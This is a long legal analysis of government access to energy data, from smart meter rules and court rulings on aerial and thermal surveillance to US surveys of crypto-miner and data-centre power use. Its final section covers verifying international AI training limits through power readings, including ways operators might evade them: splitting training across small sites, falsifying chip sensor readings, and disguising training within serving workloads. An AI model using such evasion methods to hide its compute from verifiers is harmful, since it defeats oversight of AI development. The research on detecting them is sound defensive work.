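EU Directive 2019/944 gives customers with smart meters the right to see their past electricity consumption and to receive near-real-time readings at no extra cost. It also requires EU countries to let companies such as energy suppliers and advisers obtain customers' data on equal terms, provided the companies comply with the GDPR. The 2024 gas markets directive contains a similar requirement, which the AEPD cited in its report.

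The electricity directive also requires new smart meters to be able to measure consumption at the same intervals that the national electricity market uses to settle differences between planned and actual use, now generally 15 minutes. This lets customers benefit from prices that change during the day. The CNIL's 10-minute minimum interval would still allow 15-minute readings, so the real protection has to come from the rules on who can get them.

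Implementing Regulation 2023/1162 sets out how companies should get smart meter readings. Its main obligations have applied since January 2025. Under its common procedure, the customer gives a company permission, an administrator records the permission, and the organisation holding the readings releases them. Customers can later withdraw their permission. Each country can keep its own system, whether its grid operators store the data separately or a central body stores all of it.

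The regulation is designed for organisations that offer energy services to the customer. A police force or a regulator looking for illegal activity does not offer such services, so it cannot use this procedure by presenting itself as another interested party. It needs a separate power in EU or national law.

In an EU country, a utility running a programme like Sacramento's would therefore need one legal basis to search its customers' readings for signs of cannabis and another to give the results to the police. It could not rely on having collected the readings for billing, because looking for offenders is a different purpose. A specific law could permit the programme, but that law would have to be proportionate, which is difficult when the utility examines thousands of homes whose occupants nobody suspects.

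## Factories, business premises and company records

Most of the American rulings on heat scans and power readings rely heavily on the special status of the home. A factory or an office has less protection. Inspectors still usually need a warrant to enter the parts of a business that are closed to the public, but a federal agency can demand the company's records on very little justification. In Europe, the GDPR does not protect companies as such, although the European Convention on Human Rights gives their premises some protection.

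### Photographing a chemical plant from the air

Dow Chemical's plant in Midland, Michigan, covered 2,000 acres. Much of its equipment stood in the open between buildings, because Dow thought a leak of toxic or explosive gas would be too dangerous indoors. Roofing one of these units would have cost about $15 million in 1978. The company guarded the site with a fence, closed-circuit television and motion detectors, and its employees tried to trace any plane that made several passes overhead.

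In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected two power plants on the site, with Dow's consent, to check their emissions. The EPA then asked to return and take photographs, and Dow refused. The agency said it was considering a warrant, but instead hired a commercial photographer, who took about 75 pictures from a plane at 1,200 to 12,000 feet. A trial judge found that some of them, when magnified, showed pipes and power lines half an inch thick. He ruled for Dow, but the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, reversed.

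In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that photographing a Dow plant from the air was not a search. Chief Justice Warren Burger compared the plant's outdoor areas with the ground immediately around a house, which shares much of the house's protection because family life extends into it, and with an open field, which has none. He admitted that the outdoor areas fitted neither description exactly, but thought they were closer to an open field, at least for someone looking down from public airspace, because no family life takes place between factory buildings. The camera was precise, but mapmakers commonly used the same type, and anyone with a plane could have taken the same pictures.

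Dow argued that trade secret law would have stopped a competitor from taking these photographs, so its expectation of privacy was reasonable. Burger considered this irrelevant because trade secret law is aimed at people who want to exploit a secret commercially, and the EPA wanted to regulate Dow, not compete with it. All nine justices agreed that the agency did not need express permission from Congress to photograph the plant from the air. An agency with the power to investigate can generally use ordinary methods of investigation, even if the law does not list them.

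The majority said that Dow "plainly" had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings. It added that entering any enclosed area, or using an electronic device to penetrate walls and record confidential discussions of chemical formulas, would have raised different questions. The government conceded that it might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellites. The Court did not have to decide any of these points, so they do not strictly bind lower courts. But they show that the Court was approving a view of the outside of a plant and had serious doubts about technology that reveals what happens indoors.

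Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters on this point, accused the majority of abandoning *Katz*, which had held that a search does not require physical entry. He thought the ruling made privacy depend on the method of surveillance, so privacy would suffer a "gradual decay as technology advances". He stressed the trial judge's finding that nobody could realistically see such small details except from directly above. Burger replied that the half-inch power lines stood out only because of the snow behind them, and that the photographs showed no recognisable faces or secret documents.

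Powell had the better argument about the photographs, since an enlarged image from a $22,000 camera reveals much more than a passenger could see. The majority's result is still easier to defend than a similar ruling about a building's interior, because the equipment stood in the open. The satellite example is also out of date. Companies now sell detailed satellite images to the public, so a court that followed the majority's reasoning might no longer require a warrant for them.

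### Is a heat scan of an industrial building a search?

In *Kyllo*, Justice Scalia rejected the government's reliance on *Dow Chemical*, writing that the earlier case had concerned "an industrial complex, which does not share the Fourth Amendment sanctity of the home". The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide in *Kyllo* whether officials could scan a factory without a warrant.

There are good reasons to think they could. The rule in *Kyllo* refers to a "private home", and in *Dow Chemical* the Court repeated its earlier view that the government has "greater latitude" to inspect commercial property. A heat image also shows only that part of a building is warm, which reveals little about a manufacturing process.

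The opposing argument relies on the Court's remarks about covered buildings in *Dow Chemical*. If a company has a reasonable expectation of privacy indoors, officials should not be able to avoid it by measuring what comes through the walls. The Court applied the same principle outside the home in *Katz*, which involved a telephone booth. Even Justice Stevens, in his *Kyllo* dissent, wanted the rule to cover offices, though he did not think a thermal imager was intrusive enough to violate it.

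Lower courts have not settled the question. In *United States v. Ishmael* (1995), Judge DeMoss wrote for the Fifth Circuit about a steel building in Texas with a hidden structure underneath, where agents found 770 marijuana plants. The building stood 200 to 300 yards from the Ishmaels' mobile home. The court allowed evidence from a warrantless thermal scan because the scan had not revealed intimate details. After *Kyllo*, that reasoning no longer applies to a house, but it might still apply to a separate building.

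A trial judge in Tennessee reached the opposite result shortly before *Kyllo*. Memphis police and the National Guard had used thermal imagers to scan several commercial buildings belonging to James and Carol Elkins, including one with razor wire, "No Trespassing" signs and off-duty police officers as guards. In *United States v. Elkins*, Judge Donald (2000) held that this was a search. She thought the test was whether the owners could expect privacy in what they did inside, not in the heat that escaped. She accepted that a business might have a weaker privacy claim than a home, but considered the claim reasonable for a secured building. The Sixth Circuit's *U.S. v. Elkins* (2002) reversed part of her order. According to CaseMine's *Fourth Amendment Consent and Exigent Circumstances*, the appeal judges left the thermal-imaging ruling alone because it did not affect the outcome.

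Connecticut's highest court also avoided the issue. Police in the town of Seymour had scanned a home-improvement firm's building with an Agema 210 thermal imager, the model agents had used on Kyllo's house. The trial court held that the scan was not a search. On appeal, Chief Justice McDonald (2002), in *State of Connecticut v. Michael W. Mordowanec*, noted that *Kyllo* had not addressed commercial property. He upheld the conviction because an anonymous tip and other evidence were enough to justify the warrant without the scan.

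The Seymour police had also subpoenaed two years of electricity records, which showed that monthly use had risen by 474 kWh, an increase consistent with one 1,000-watt lamp running for about 15 hours a day. But the account covered only the first floor, and the marijuana was on the second. As in *Kyllo* and *McIntyre*, officers had unintentionally given a judge misleading electricity evidence. This mistake is easier to make when a business shares a building with other tenants, because a meter may not cover the whole address or the floor under investigation.

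A court deciding the question today would probably look at how much the scan revealed. Judges would then have to decide which details of a factory are sensitive enough to protect, a task Scalia thought unworkable for houses. One image of a warm roof would probably not reveal such details. A long series of measurements that showed when each production line ran, or which process it used, would be much closer to the wall-penetrating microphone that worried the majority in *Dow Chemical*. So would a recorder that officials attached to a factory's power cable.

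### Warrants for inspecting a business

The Supreme Court decided *See v. City of Seattle* in 1967, on the same day as *Camara*, the case about home inspections, and applied the same rule to businesses. Norman See had been convicted for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant. The Court reversed the conviction, holding that a business owner, like the occupant of a home, has a right to be free from unreasonable official entries. The rule covers only the parts of a business closed to the public. The justices also expected that officials would have good reason to inspect businesses in many situations where they could not inspect homes.

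*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) concerned a federal law that let workplace safety inspectors enter almost any business without a warrant. Bill Barlow, who ran an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, would not let an inspector past the customer area. The Supreme Court ruled for Barlow, five to three. It noted that merchants had been among the main victims of the general warrants that British officials used in the American colonies, and concluded that the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes.

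The warrant that *Barlow's* requires is easy to get because the agency does not have to suspect the particular business. It can instead show that it chose the business under a general enforcement plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry. Stevens, dissenting, doubted that such a warrant would add much protection, but it does at least prevent an individual inspector from choosing a business out of spite, and it tells the owner what the inspector may examine. An inspector needs no warrant to observe what any member of the public could see.

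### Closely regulated industries

The Supreme Court has made an exception to the warrant requirement for industries that the government regulates so closely that owners must expect regular inspections. It has recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a vehicle junkyard. The junkyard case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), sets the conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant.

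In November 1982, five police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked to see his licence and the book in which state law required him to record vehicles. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from cars and parts in the yard, and found that some were stolen. The Court upheld the inspection by six votes to three. It held that an inspection without a warrant is reasonable in a closely regulated industry if it meets three conditions:

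- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
- inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work;
- the law provides an adequate substitute for a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

New York met the third condition because its law allowed inspections only during business hours, and only of vehicles, parts and the required records. The Court thought surprise was necessary because stolen parts move quickly through a junkyard. It did not matter to the Court that police officers carried out the inspection or that it could lead to prosecution. In *Naperville*, by contrast, the judges counted the absence of police and the low risk of prosecution in the city's favour. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Burger*, thought New York had used an administrative scheme simply to let police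 look for evidence of crime.

The exception depends heavily on existing regulation, so a government cannot create it just by deciding that an industry is important. Powell had made a related point in *Dow Chemical*, arguing that the Court allowed "greater latitude" to inspect businesses because the inspection schemes themselves protected the owner, and that the Clean Air Act contained no such scheme for entering plants without a warrant.

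### Hotel registers and the right to object first

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned business records rather than premises. As *SCOTUS decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel* explains, the city required hotels to record details about their guests, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused committed a crime. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show the records on demand, because hotels had no opportunity for what it called "precompliance review", according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. Such a review lets a neutral decision-maker consider a business's objection before the business faces punishment for refusing.

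The right belonged to the hotels, not their guests. Under the third-party doctrine, guests may have no constitutional claim over what they wrote in the register, but the hotel still has its own interest in its records. A private utility could similarly object to an official demand for its customer data, even if *Miller* prevented the customers from objecting.

The Court did not make access to records very difficult. Police could use an administrative subpoena, and the hotel would have to initiate any challenge to it. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) notes that police could also get an ordinary warrant or act without one in an emergency. The city attorney, Mike Feuer, called the ruling "narrow" and expected to write a replacement law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015).

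Los Angeles had argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry. Justice Sotomayor (2015), writing for the majority, disagreed because nothing about running a hotel poses a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" comparable to that posed by the four recognised industries. Most of the rules for hotels, such as those on licences and hygiene, also applied to many other businesses. If such rules made an industry closely regulated, the exception would cover most of the economy. Sotomayor added that the city's law would have failed the conditions in *Burger* even if hotels had been closely regulated.

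Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, thought the Court appeared to be restricting its earlier doctrine on closely regulated industries. That is a fair reading, since the majority treated the exception as covering only a few industries and made danger an important test for whether another qualified. Scalia, in dissent, thought hotels had long been closely regulated and that operators would keep honest registers only if police could check them by surprise. The majority answered that officers could get a warrant without telling the hotel or, if they suspected someone would alter the register, guard it until a judge ruled.

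### Agency demands for corporate records

If an agency does give a company a chance to object, the company will usually lose. The main precedent is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, and a court had enforced the order. The commission then told the companies to file detailed reports showing how they were complying. They objected that the commission was fishing for evidence of new violations.

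Justice Robert Jackson rejected the objection. He compared an agency to a grand jury, the panel that investigates possible crimes, and wrote that it could investigate a company "just because it wants assurance" that the company is obeying the law. He also wrote that corporations could not claim the same right to privacy as individuals, partly because the state gives them special privileges. His opinion established the lenient test for administrative subpoenas, which requires only that the agency have authority for its inquiry and that its demand be reasonably relevant and not too indefinite.

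Later courts have added that a demand must not be unreasonably burdensome, but large companies rarely succeed with that objection. The Ninth Circuit used much the same test for home electricity records in *Golden Valley*. A corporation also cannot refuse to produce documents on the ground that they might incriminate it, because the Supreme Court has held that the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals.

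In *Morton Salt*, the companies had to prepare new reports about their own conduct rather than hand over existing records. Together with the inspection cases, this means an agency may need a warrant to enter a factory and see which machines are running, yet it can order the factory to report which machines ran and for how long if a statute authorizes it.

The difference has some justification. A company that receives a written demand knows exactly what the government wants, has time to consult a lawyer and does not have to let an official into the building. It can also argue about relevance before it discloses anything, whereas Dow learned about the EPA's photographs only after the flight.

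The most promising objection is often that the agency lacks authority. *Morton Salt* makes it easy for an agency to use an investigative power it already has, but does not grant new powers. Jackson also warned that a demand could be so sweeping and unrelated to a proper inquiry that it exceeded the agency's power. Other laws can limit how an agency collects information, as the federal government found when it surveyed cryptocurrency miners about their power use in 2024.

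### When disclosing a trade secret requires compensation

An agency that can legally obtain confidential information is not necessarily free to publish it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) concerned health, safety and environmental data that Monsanto had given the EPA to register pesticides. The company had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data. Federal law allowed the agency to use them when considering competitors' applications, and to release some of them to the public.

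The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose if state law treats it as such. Its value depends on keeping other people out, so disclosure can destroy the property even though the owner still has the information. Whether disclosure was a taking depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it handed over the data. The answer changed with the law:

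| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA had to protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The law said in advance how the EPA could use and disclose the data | No |

For the final period, the Court reasoned that Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to submit data in exchange for permission to sell its products. Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the government from disclosing the data and could only seek compensation afterwards.

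Under the ruling, governments can avoid paying by passing a law that announces the disclosure in advance and makes it a condition of doing business. The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, limited this in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). It struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. In return, the companies got only permission to keep selling a lawful product, which was not comparable to Monsanto's registrations.

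*Monsanto* is also a weak basis for objecting to collection alone. If an agency keeps the information secret and uses it only to regulate the company, the owner still has a trade secret. In *Dow Chemical*, the Court thought Dow might have a claim for compensation if the government used the photographs to compete with it, and noted that federal law already limited the EPA's disclosure of trade secrets.

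### Companies and European data protection

The GDPR expressly excludes information about companies as such, including their names, legal form and contact details. A factory's hourly power readings are therefore not normally personal data, even if they reveal a lot about production. The Spanish judgment on meter codes would not help a large manufacturer, because the code would identify a company rather than a person.

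The distinction between company data and personal data is less clear for a small business. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), a case on the publication of farm subsidies, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a legal entity could rely on data protection rights if its official name identified a living person. Meter readings from a workshop with a single owner could also be personal data if they showed when the owner started and stopped work. So could readings from one employee's office, but a total for a site with hundreds of workers would rarely reveal anything about an individual.

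### Searches of business premises under Article 8

Companies have more success with Article 8 of the European Convention. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights extended it to a lawyer's office. Police had searched the office's filing cabinets to find out who wrote an insulting letter to a judge. The court reasoned that people form many of their relationships at work, and that professional and private activities often cannot be separated. The French text of the convention also uses *domicile*, which is broader than "home".

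The court found the search of Niemietz's office disproportionate, even though a German judge had authorised it, because the warrant described the documents in general terms and the search threatened client confidentiality. But the court added that governments might have more freedom to interfere with business premises than with homes.

Niemietz was an individual, but in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002) the court applied Article 8 to companies. French officials investigating road builders for illegal agreements had raided 56 firms on the same day in 1985, without a judge's authorisation, and seized several thousand documents. The court held that a company's offices could count as its home in certain circumstances. It found a violation because French law at the time gave the officials very wide powers without requiring a judge's approval or providing other adequate safeguards.

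Neither case means that a company can keep its data from a regulator. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax officials demanded a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared. The European Court of Human Rights treated the demand as an interference with the companies' rights but upheld it, because the companies had mixed their files, the officials had a legitimate reason to check tax records, and Norwegian law provided safeguards, including the return or destruction of the copy after the audit. The court also accepted that a state has more freedom when its measures affect companies instead of individuals. This test is stricter than the one in *Morton Salt* because the government has to show that its demand is proportionate, but the government can still justify collecting a great deal of data.

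EU law places a separate limit on what inspectors may look for once they are inside. The European Commission suspected that a subsidiary of the German railway company Deutsche Bahn was giving other companies in the group unfair discounts on electricity for trains. In March 2011 it sent inspectors to Deutsche Bahn's offices. Before they left, the Commission also told them about a complaint against a different subsidiary, which ran freight terminals, but the written decision ordering the inspection did not mention that complaint. The inspectors found documents about the terminals, and the Commission used them to order two more inspections.

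In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission did not need a judge's permission before an inspection, because courts could fully review the inspection afterwards. But it annulled the second and third inspection decisions. The Commission must state the subject of an inspection so that the company knows what it must cooperate with and can defend itself. If inspectors happen to find evidence of something else, the Commission may open a new inquiry, but it may not tell inspectors about an unrelated suspicion beforehand and then treat the evidence they find as accidental.

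The result resembles purpose limitation in data protection law, but it rests on a company's rights of defence and the protection of its premises. EU competition inspectors who enter a company's premises to examine electricity discounts cannot use the visit to search for evidence about freight terminals. The Commission can still investigate both subjects if its decision identifies both and it has sufficient grounds for each.

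## The 2024 US survey of cryptocurrency miners' power use

A federal agency needs little justification to demand a company's records, but it can still lose in court if it skips the required procedure. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the US Department of Energy, ordered 82 cryptocurrency mining companies to report their electricity use. By the end of February, a Texas judge had blocked the survey and the agency had withdrawn it. The dispute in *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy* (2024) concerned a law about government paperwork and whether there was a real emergency. The judge did not decide whether a computing site's power data are constitutionally private.

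### What the agency asked

Bitcoin miners run large halls of specialised computers that try to solve a mathematical puzzle by trial and error. Each attempt is called a hash, and the first miner to solve the puzzle earns new bitcoin. This method is known as proof of work. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated that mining accounted for as much as 2.2 percent of US electricity consumption.

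Texas Blockchain Council and Riot Platforms' *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) describes the 26-page form, EIA-862. A company first had to state whether it mined a proof-of-work currency. If it did, it had to report every month on each of its facilities, giving:

- the electricity the facility used and the percentage that went to mining;
- its electricity provider and other energy supplies;
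- the number and age of its mining machines, their electric load and their hash rate, meaning how many hashes they performed per second.

The EIA asked companies directly what kind of computing they did and how much power it took, so it had no need to infer their workloads from power use.

Companies that received the survey had to answer it. The EIA relied on a 1974 law that requires businesses engaged in "major energy consumption" to provide information the agency considers necessary or appropriate. Companies that didn't respond faced a civil penalty of up to $12,937 a day, or about $388,000 for a 30-day delay, and those that wilfully refused could also face a criminal fine. Companies began receiving the form around 9 February, and their first answers were due on 23 February.

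### The Paperwork Reduction Act

Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act in 1980 to control what the Supreme Court later called the federal bureaucracy's "seemingly insatiable appetite for data". A federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies must normally take three steps:

1. It publishes a notice and gives the public 60 days to comment on whether the information is necessary and how much work it will take to provide.
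2. It considers the comments and sends its proposal to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office.
3. If OMB approves, the agency prints a control number on the form. Nobody can be penalised for ignoring a form that lacks a valid number.

In an emergency, an agency can ask OMB to approve a collection of information before the public has commented. The information must be essential to the agency's mission, and the agency must need it sooner than the normal process allows. The agency must also have a reason for not following that process, such as a reasonable likelihood of public harm.

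Joseph DeCarolis, then head of the EIA, made such a request on 24 January 2024, and OMB approved it two days later. He argued that a rise in the price of bitcoin would encourage more mining just after a cold snap had increased demand for electricity, and that together these could cause peaks in demand that affected the grid and consumer prices. His only past example was from New York in 2018. He acknowledged that the EIA "cannot quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm", but wrote that it felt "a sense of urgency".

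The EIA had a stronger case for collecting the data than for treating the situation as an emergency. It had found no authoritative source on how much electricity miners used, and it thought they could quickly move their equipment to places with cheaper power, which would make grid planning harder. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that filed a brief in the case, argued that the survey would help prevent power cuts and price spikes during extreme weather the following winter. But the group noted that normal approval takes several months, so the EIA might have obtained that approval before winter began. The agency did not plan to publish its findings until the second half of 2024.

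The need for data was already clear in April 2023, when the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, told a Senate committee that she hoped to start a mandatory survey in 2024.

### The miners' objections

Riot Platforms, a publicly traded company that mines bitcoin in Rockdale, Texas, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued on 22 February. They argued that there was no emergency and that the EIA had not tried to consult the public. They also pointed out that OMB had approved the form for 189 days, nine more than the Paperwork Reduction Act allows and 99 more than OMB's own regulations do.

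The miners blamed political pressure. Senator Elizabeth Warren had urged Granholm to act faster, and in 2022 the White House had raised the possibility of limiting or eliminating energy-intensive mining. The miners also denied endangering the grid, since they can switch off within moments and many in Texas had done so during a winter storm in 2022. This was a good argument against an emergency but a weaker one against a survey, because reliable data on miners' electricity use would have been a good way to test it.

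Texas Blockchain Council and Riot Platforms argued that competitors could use the survey answers to "reverse engineer" a mining operation. Their claim about confidential business information concerned the machines more than the electricity. For example, if a site uses 100 megawatts for mining and performs 4 million trillion hashes a second, its machines use 25 joules per trillion hashes, a measure of their efficiency. A competitor who also knew the site's electricity price could estimate what it cost to mine a bitcoin there.

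The EIA had promised to protect only contact details and any electricity bills that companies attached. It described everything else as public information that it could publish under the company's name. It could also pass answers to other agencies and use them for regulation or law enforcement.

The miners had good reason to object to publication at this level of detail. Unlike Monsanto, which had submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, they would have received nothing for their answers. The claim of secrecy was probably weaker for Riot's overall figures, because the company already published updates on its production and operations.

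The miners also argued that the 1974 law let the EIA ask about energy consumption but not about sensitive details such as hash rates. This argument could have limited the survey even if the agency had followed every required procedure. But the law also covers "other data" relating to its purposes, and a machine's efficiency helps explain how much power it uses. A court might still have found some of the questions excessive.

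The miners did not bring a constitutional claim, although they expressed concern in a footnote to their complaint about the collection of sensitive information for law enforcement without a warrant or subpoena. A constitutional claim would have been hard to win under the lenient test in *Morton Salt*.

### The restraining order

Rowe (2024) reported that Judge Alan Albright heard the case on 23 February and granted a temporary restraining order the same day, hours before the deadline. The EIA had tried to avoid the order by promising not to enforce the survey until 25 March. Albright was not satisfied, because the promise didn't bind the other defendants and he doubted that anyone could enforce it. The promise also didn't address the cost of filling in the form.

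A company seeking a temporary restraining order must show that without it, the company would suffer harm a court could not put right later. Albright relied mainly on the cost of compliance, which companies generally cannot recover from the government (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2024). The EIA had estimated that the form would take 30 minutes a month, but Riot had already spent more than 40 hours on it. After looking at the form, Albright called the agency's estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading".

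He also found that the miners were likely to win, because the facts the government relied on "fall far short" of justifying an emergency request. He considered this sufficient, so he did not examine whether the 1974 law covered hash rates. He listed disclosure of business secrets among the harms the miners alleged, but did not analyse it. The order therefore gives little support to a data centre arguing that its power use is a trade secret.

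Albright barred the government from requiring Riot or the council's members to answer the survey and from collecting the survey data. Officials also had to set aside any answers they had already received and could not share them. He issued the order one day after the miners sued, before the government had fully argued its side, and it was to last 14 days.

### The settlement

The EIA withdrew the survey on 26 February, before a fuller hearing. Under the settlement, *Notice of Agreement* (Newman, Rollins and colleagues, 2024), it agreed to destroy all the data it had received and any that arrived later. It also agreed to publish a new notice, allow 60 days for comments, and follow the normal process if it still wanted to survey miners. The government paid $2,199.45 towards the miners' legal costs and admitted no wrongdoing. The miners remained free to challenge any future survey.

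The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order* (2024) closed the case on 1 March without a final ruling on whether the survey was lawful. The settlement did not prevent the EIA from asking the same questions again after a proper comment period.

The Paperwork Reduction Act is also of limited use to computing companies in general. It binds federal agencies but not states or cities, and it does not normally apply when an agency is investigating a particular company. A federal regulator that suspected a data centre of breaking the law could demand its power records without first publishing a notice.

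### Pilot surveys of data centres

After the settlement, the EIA told Fortune (2024) that it hoped to work with mining companies to give the public a clear picture of their energy use. It is unclear whether the agency published the new notice about miners. Its later work has covered data centres more broadly.

The EIA had little success with an earlier voluntary survey. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, a pilot study that the EIA reported on in 2021 approached 50 facilities and received nine responses. The agency nevertheless began with voluntary studies again. On 25 March 2026, it announced three, in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies and would ask each about the energy use of at least one data centre. Kearney reported that Tristan Abbey, who now heads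 the EIA, planned to introduce the surveys in phases and expected them to produce "a patchwork quilt" of information on which to base a larger survey.

On the day of the announcement, Senators Warren and Josh Hawley asked Abbey for much more, including a mandatory annual survey of hourly, annual and peak electricity use, with public results (letter published by Senator Warren's office, 2026). They also wanted to know how much energy went to AI servers and how much to general cloud computing.

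Abbey's reply, EIA (2026), committed the agency to less. The pilots included questions about annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling, the age and size of buildings, servers, and power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Abbey did not mention hourly data or separate figures for AI. He listed "classification of data center types" but did not name the types. These types could describe who uses a building, such as one company or many tenants, rather than what its computers do.

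Abbey planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by a mandatory survey. This time the EIA would follow the normal notice and comment process. A week later, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the pilots were voluntary and covered only a fraction of the country's data centres.

### The proposed national form

On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, and that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year. The EIA estimates that these would take 12,200 hours in total, or almost nine hours each, compared with the half hour it estimated for the miners.

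| | Miners' form, 2024 | Pilots, 2026 | Proposed EIA-872 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies answer? | Yes, until the EIA withdrew it | No | Not stated in the notice |
| How often | Monthly | Once per pilot | Annually |
| Questions about the kind of computing | Proof-of-work mining, its share of power and hash rate | Type of data centre, with no types named | Question list not in the notice |
| Confidentiality | Most answers public by company name | Not stated in the announcement or Abbey's letter | Published only as combined figures |

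The 2024 form is the only one of the three on which the EIA is known to have asked specifically what the computers were doing. The notice for EIA-872 refers to "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", which could cover a question about AI, but it does not mention one.

The confidentiality terms have changed even more than the questions. The EIA would collect the new data under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. An agency that promises confidentiality under that law can use identifiable answers only for statistics, unless the company agrees otherwise. Without that agreement, the EIA could not give a regulator one site's answers to help identify its workload. This removes much of what the miners objected to in 2024, but it also makes the survey unsuitable for checking individual data centres.

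According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on foreign coverage, Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would make the EIA include computing sites in Form 861. Utilities already use that form to report their electricity sales each year. The agency could then learn about a data centre's consumption from utilities, without asking its operator. It is unclear from the report whether the bill has become law.

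The public can comment on EIA-872 until 26 January 2027. The EIA cannot begin collecting answers until OMB approves the form, and a lawsuit like Riot's would be premature before then. It would also be harder to win, because the agency is no longer claiming an emergency. Opponents would probably have to argue that particular questions were unnecessary or went beyond the 1974 law, issues Albright never had to decide.

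## What the rulings imply for inferring a data centre's work from its power

No court appears to have ruled on inferring a data centre's workload from its power use. The nearest decisions concern homes, hotels, a chemical plant and salt producers, so lawyers have to argue about data centres by analogy. How well an analogy works depends mainly on how the government gets the power readings.

### Why anyone would check computing through power

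Most of the proposals concern possible future agreements between governments to limit the training of very large AI models. Each government would want to check that the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres in satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that an operator might still evade the rules by splitting a large training job among several small data centres.

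Researchers like power readings because an outsider can take them without trusting the operator. Chips also have built-in sensors, but Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the operator's software could report false readings or replay old ones. Researchers mostly want to distinguish training a model from running a finished one to answer users' requests. Engineers call the latter inference, but "serving" avoids confusion with the inferences that investigators draw.

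Recent studies distinguished training from other work fairly well when power readings were frequent enough. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, an AI chip, and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work for five seconds at a time. Their software told training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent when they disguised training by mixing small updates with ordinary serving. It rose to at least 98 percent after they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared an H200's current with the work its operator had declared. The software found all 188 periods of training hidden within serving and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The evidence for a meter serving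 a whole data centre comes from simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for the repeating power pattern created when many chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second. The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute recordings, but it needed about two readings a second.

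### Watching from outside

In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned a flight to take heat images of a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. According to the civil rights organisation NAACP, aerial images from March showed 35 gas turbines at the site, and heat images from April showed that nearly all of them were running. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* puts the number giving off heat at 33, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. In May the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) reported an announcement that xAI would remove some of the turbines.

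The dispute was about air pollution. The images showed that the site was generating power, but not whether its computers were training a model or serving users. They also raised no Fourth Amendment question, because a private group had commissioned them for its own purposes. The same is true of the drone footage that a news organisation took of xAI's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, described in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. The NAACP later sued xAI over 27 turbines there, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*.

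If a US agency had ordered the Memphis flight, it probably would not have needed a warrant to take thermal images of the outdoor turbines. The closest ruling is *Dow Chemical*, which allowed aerial photographs of industrial equipment in the open. A heat camera records what an ordinary camera does not, but *Kyllo* restricted heat cameras only for homes.

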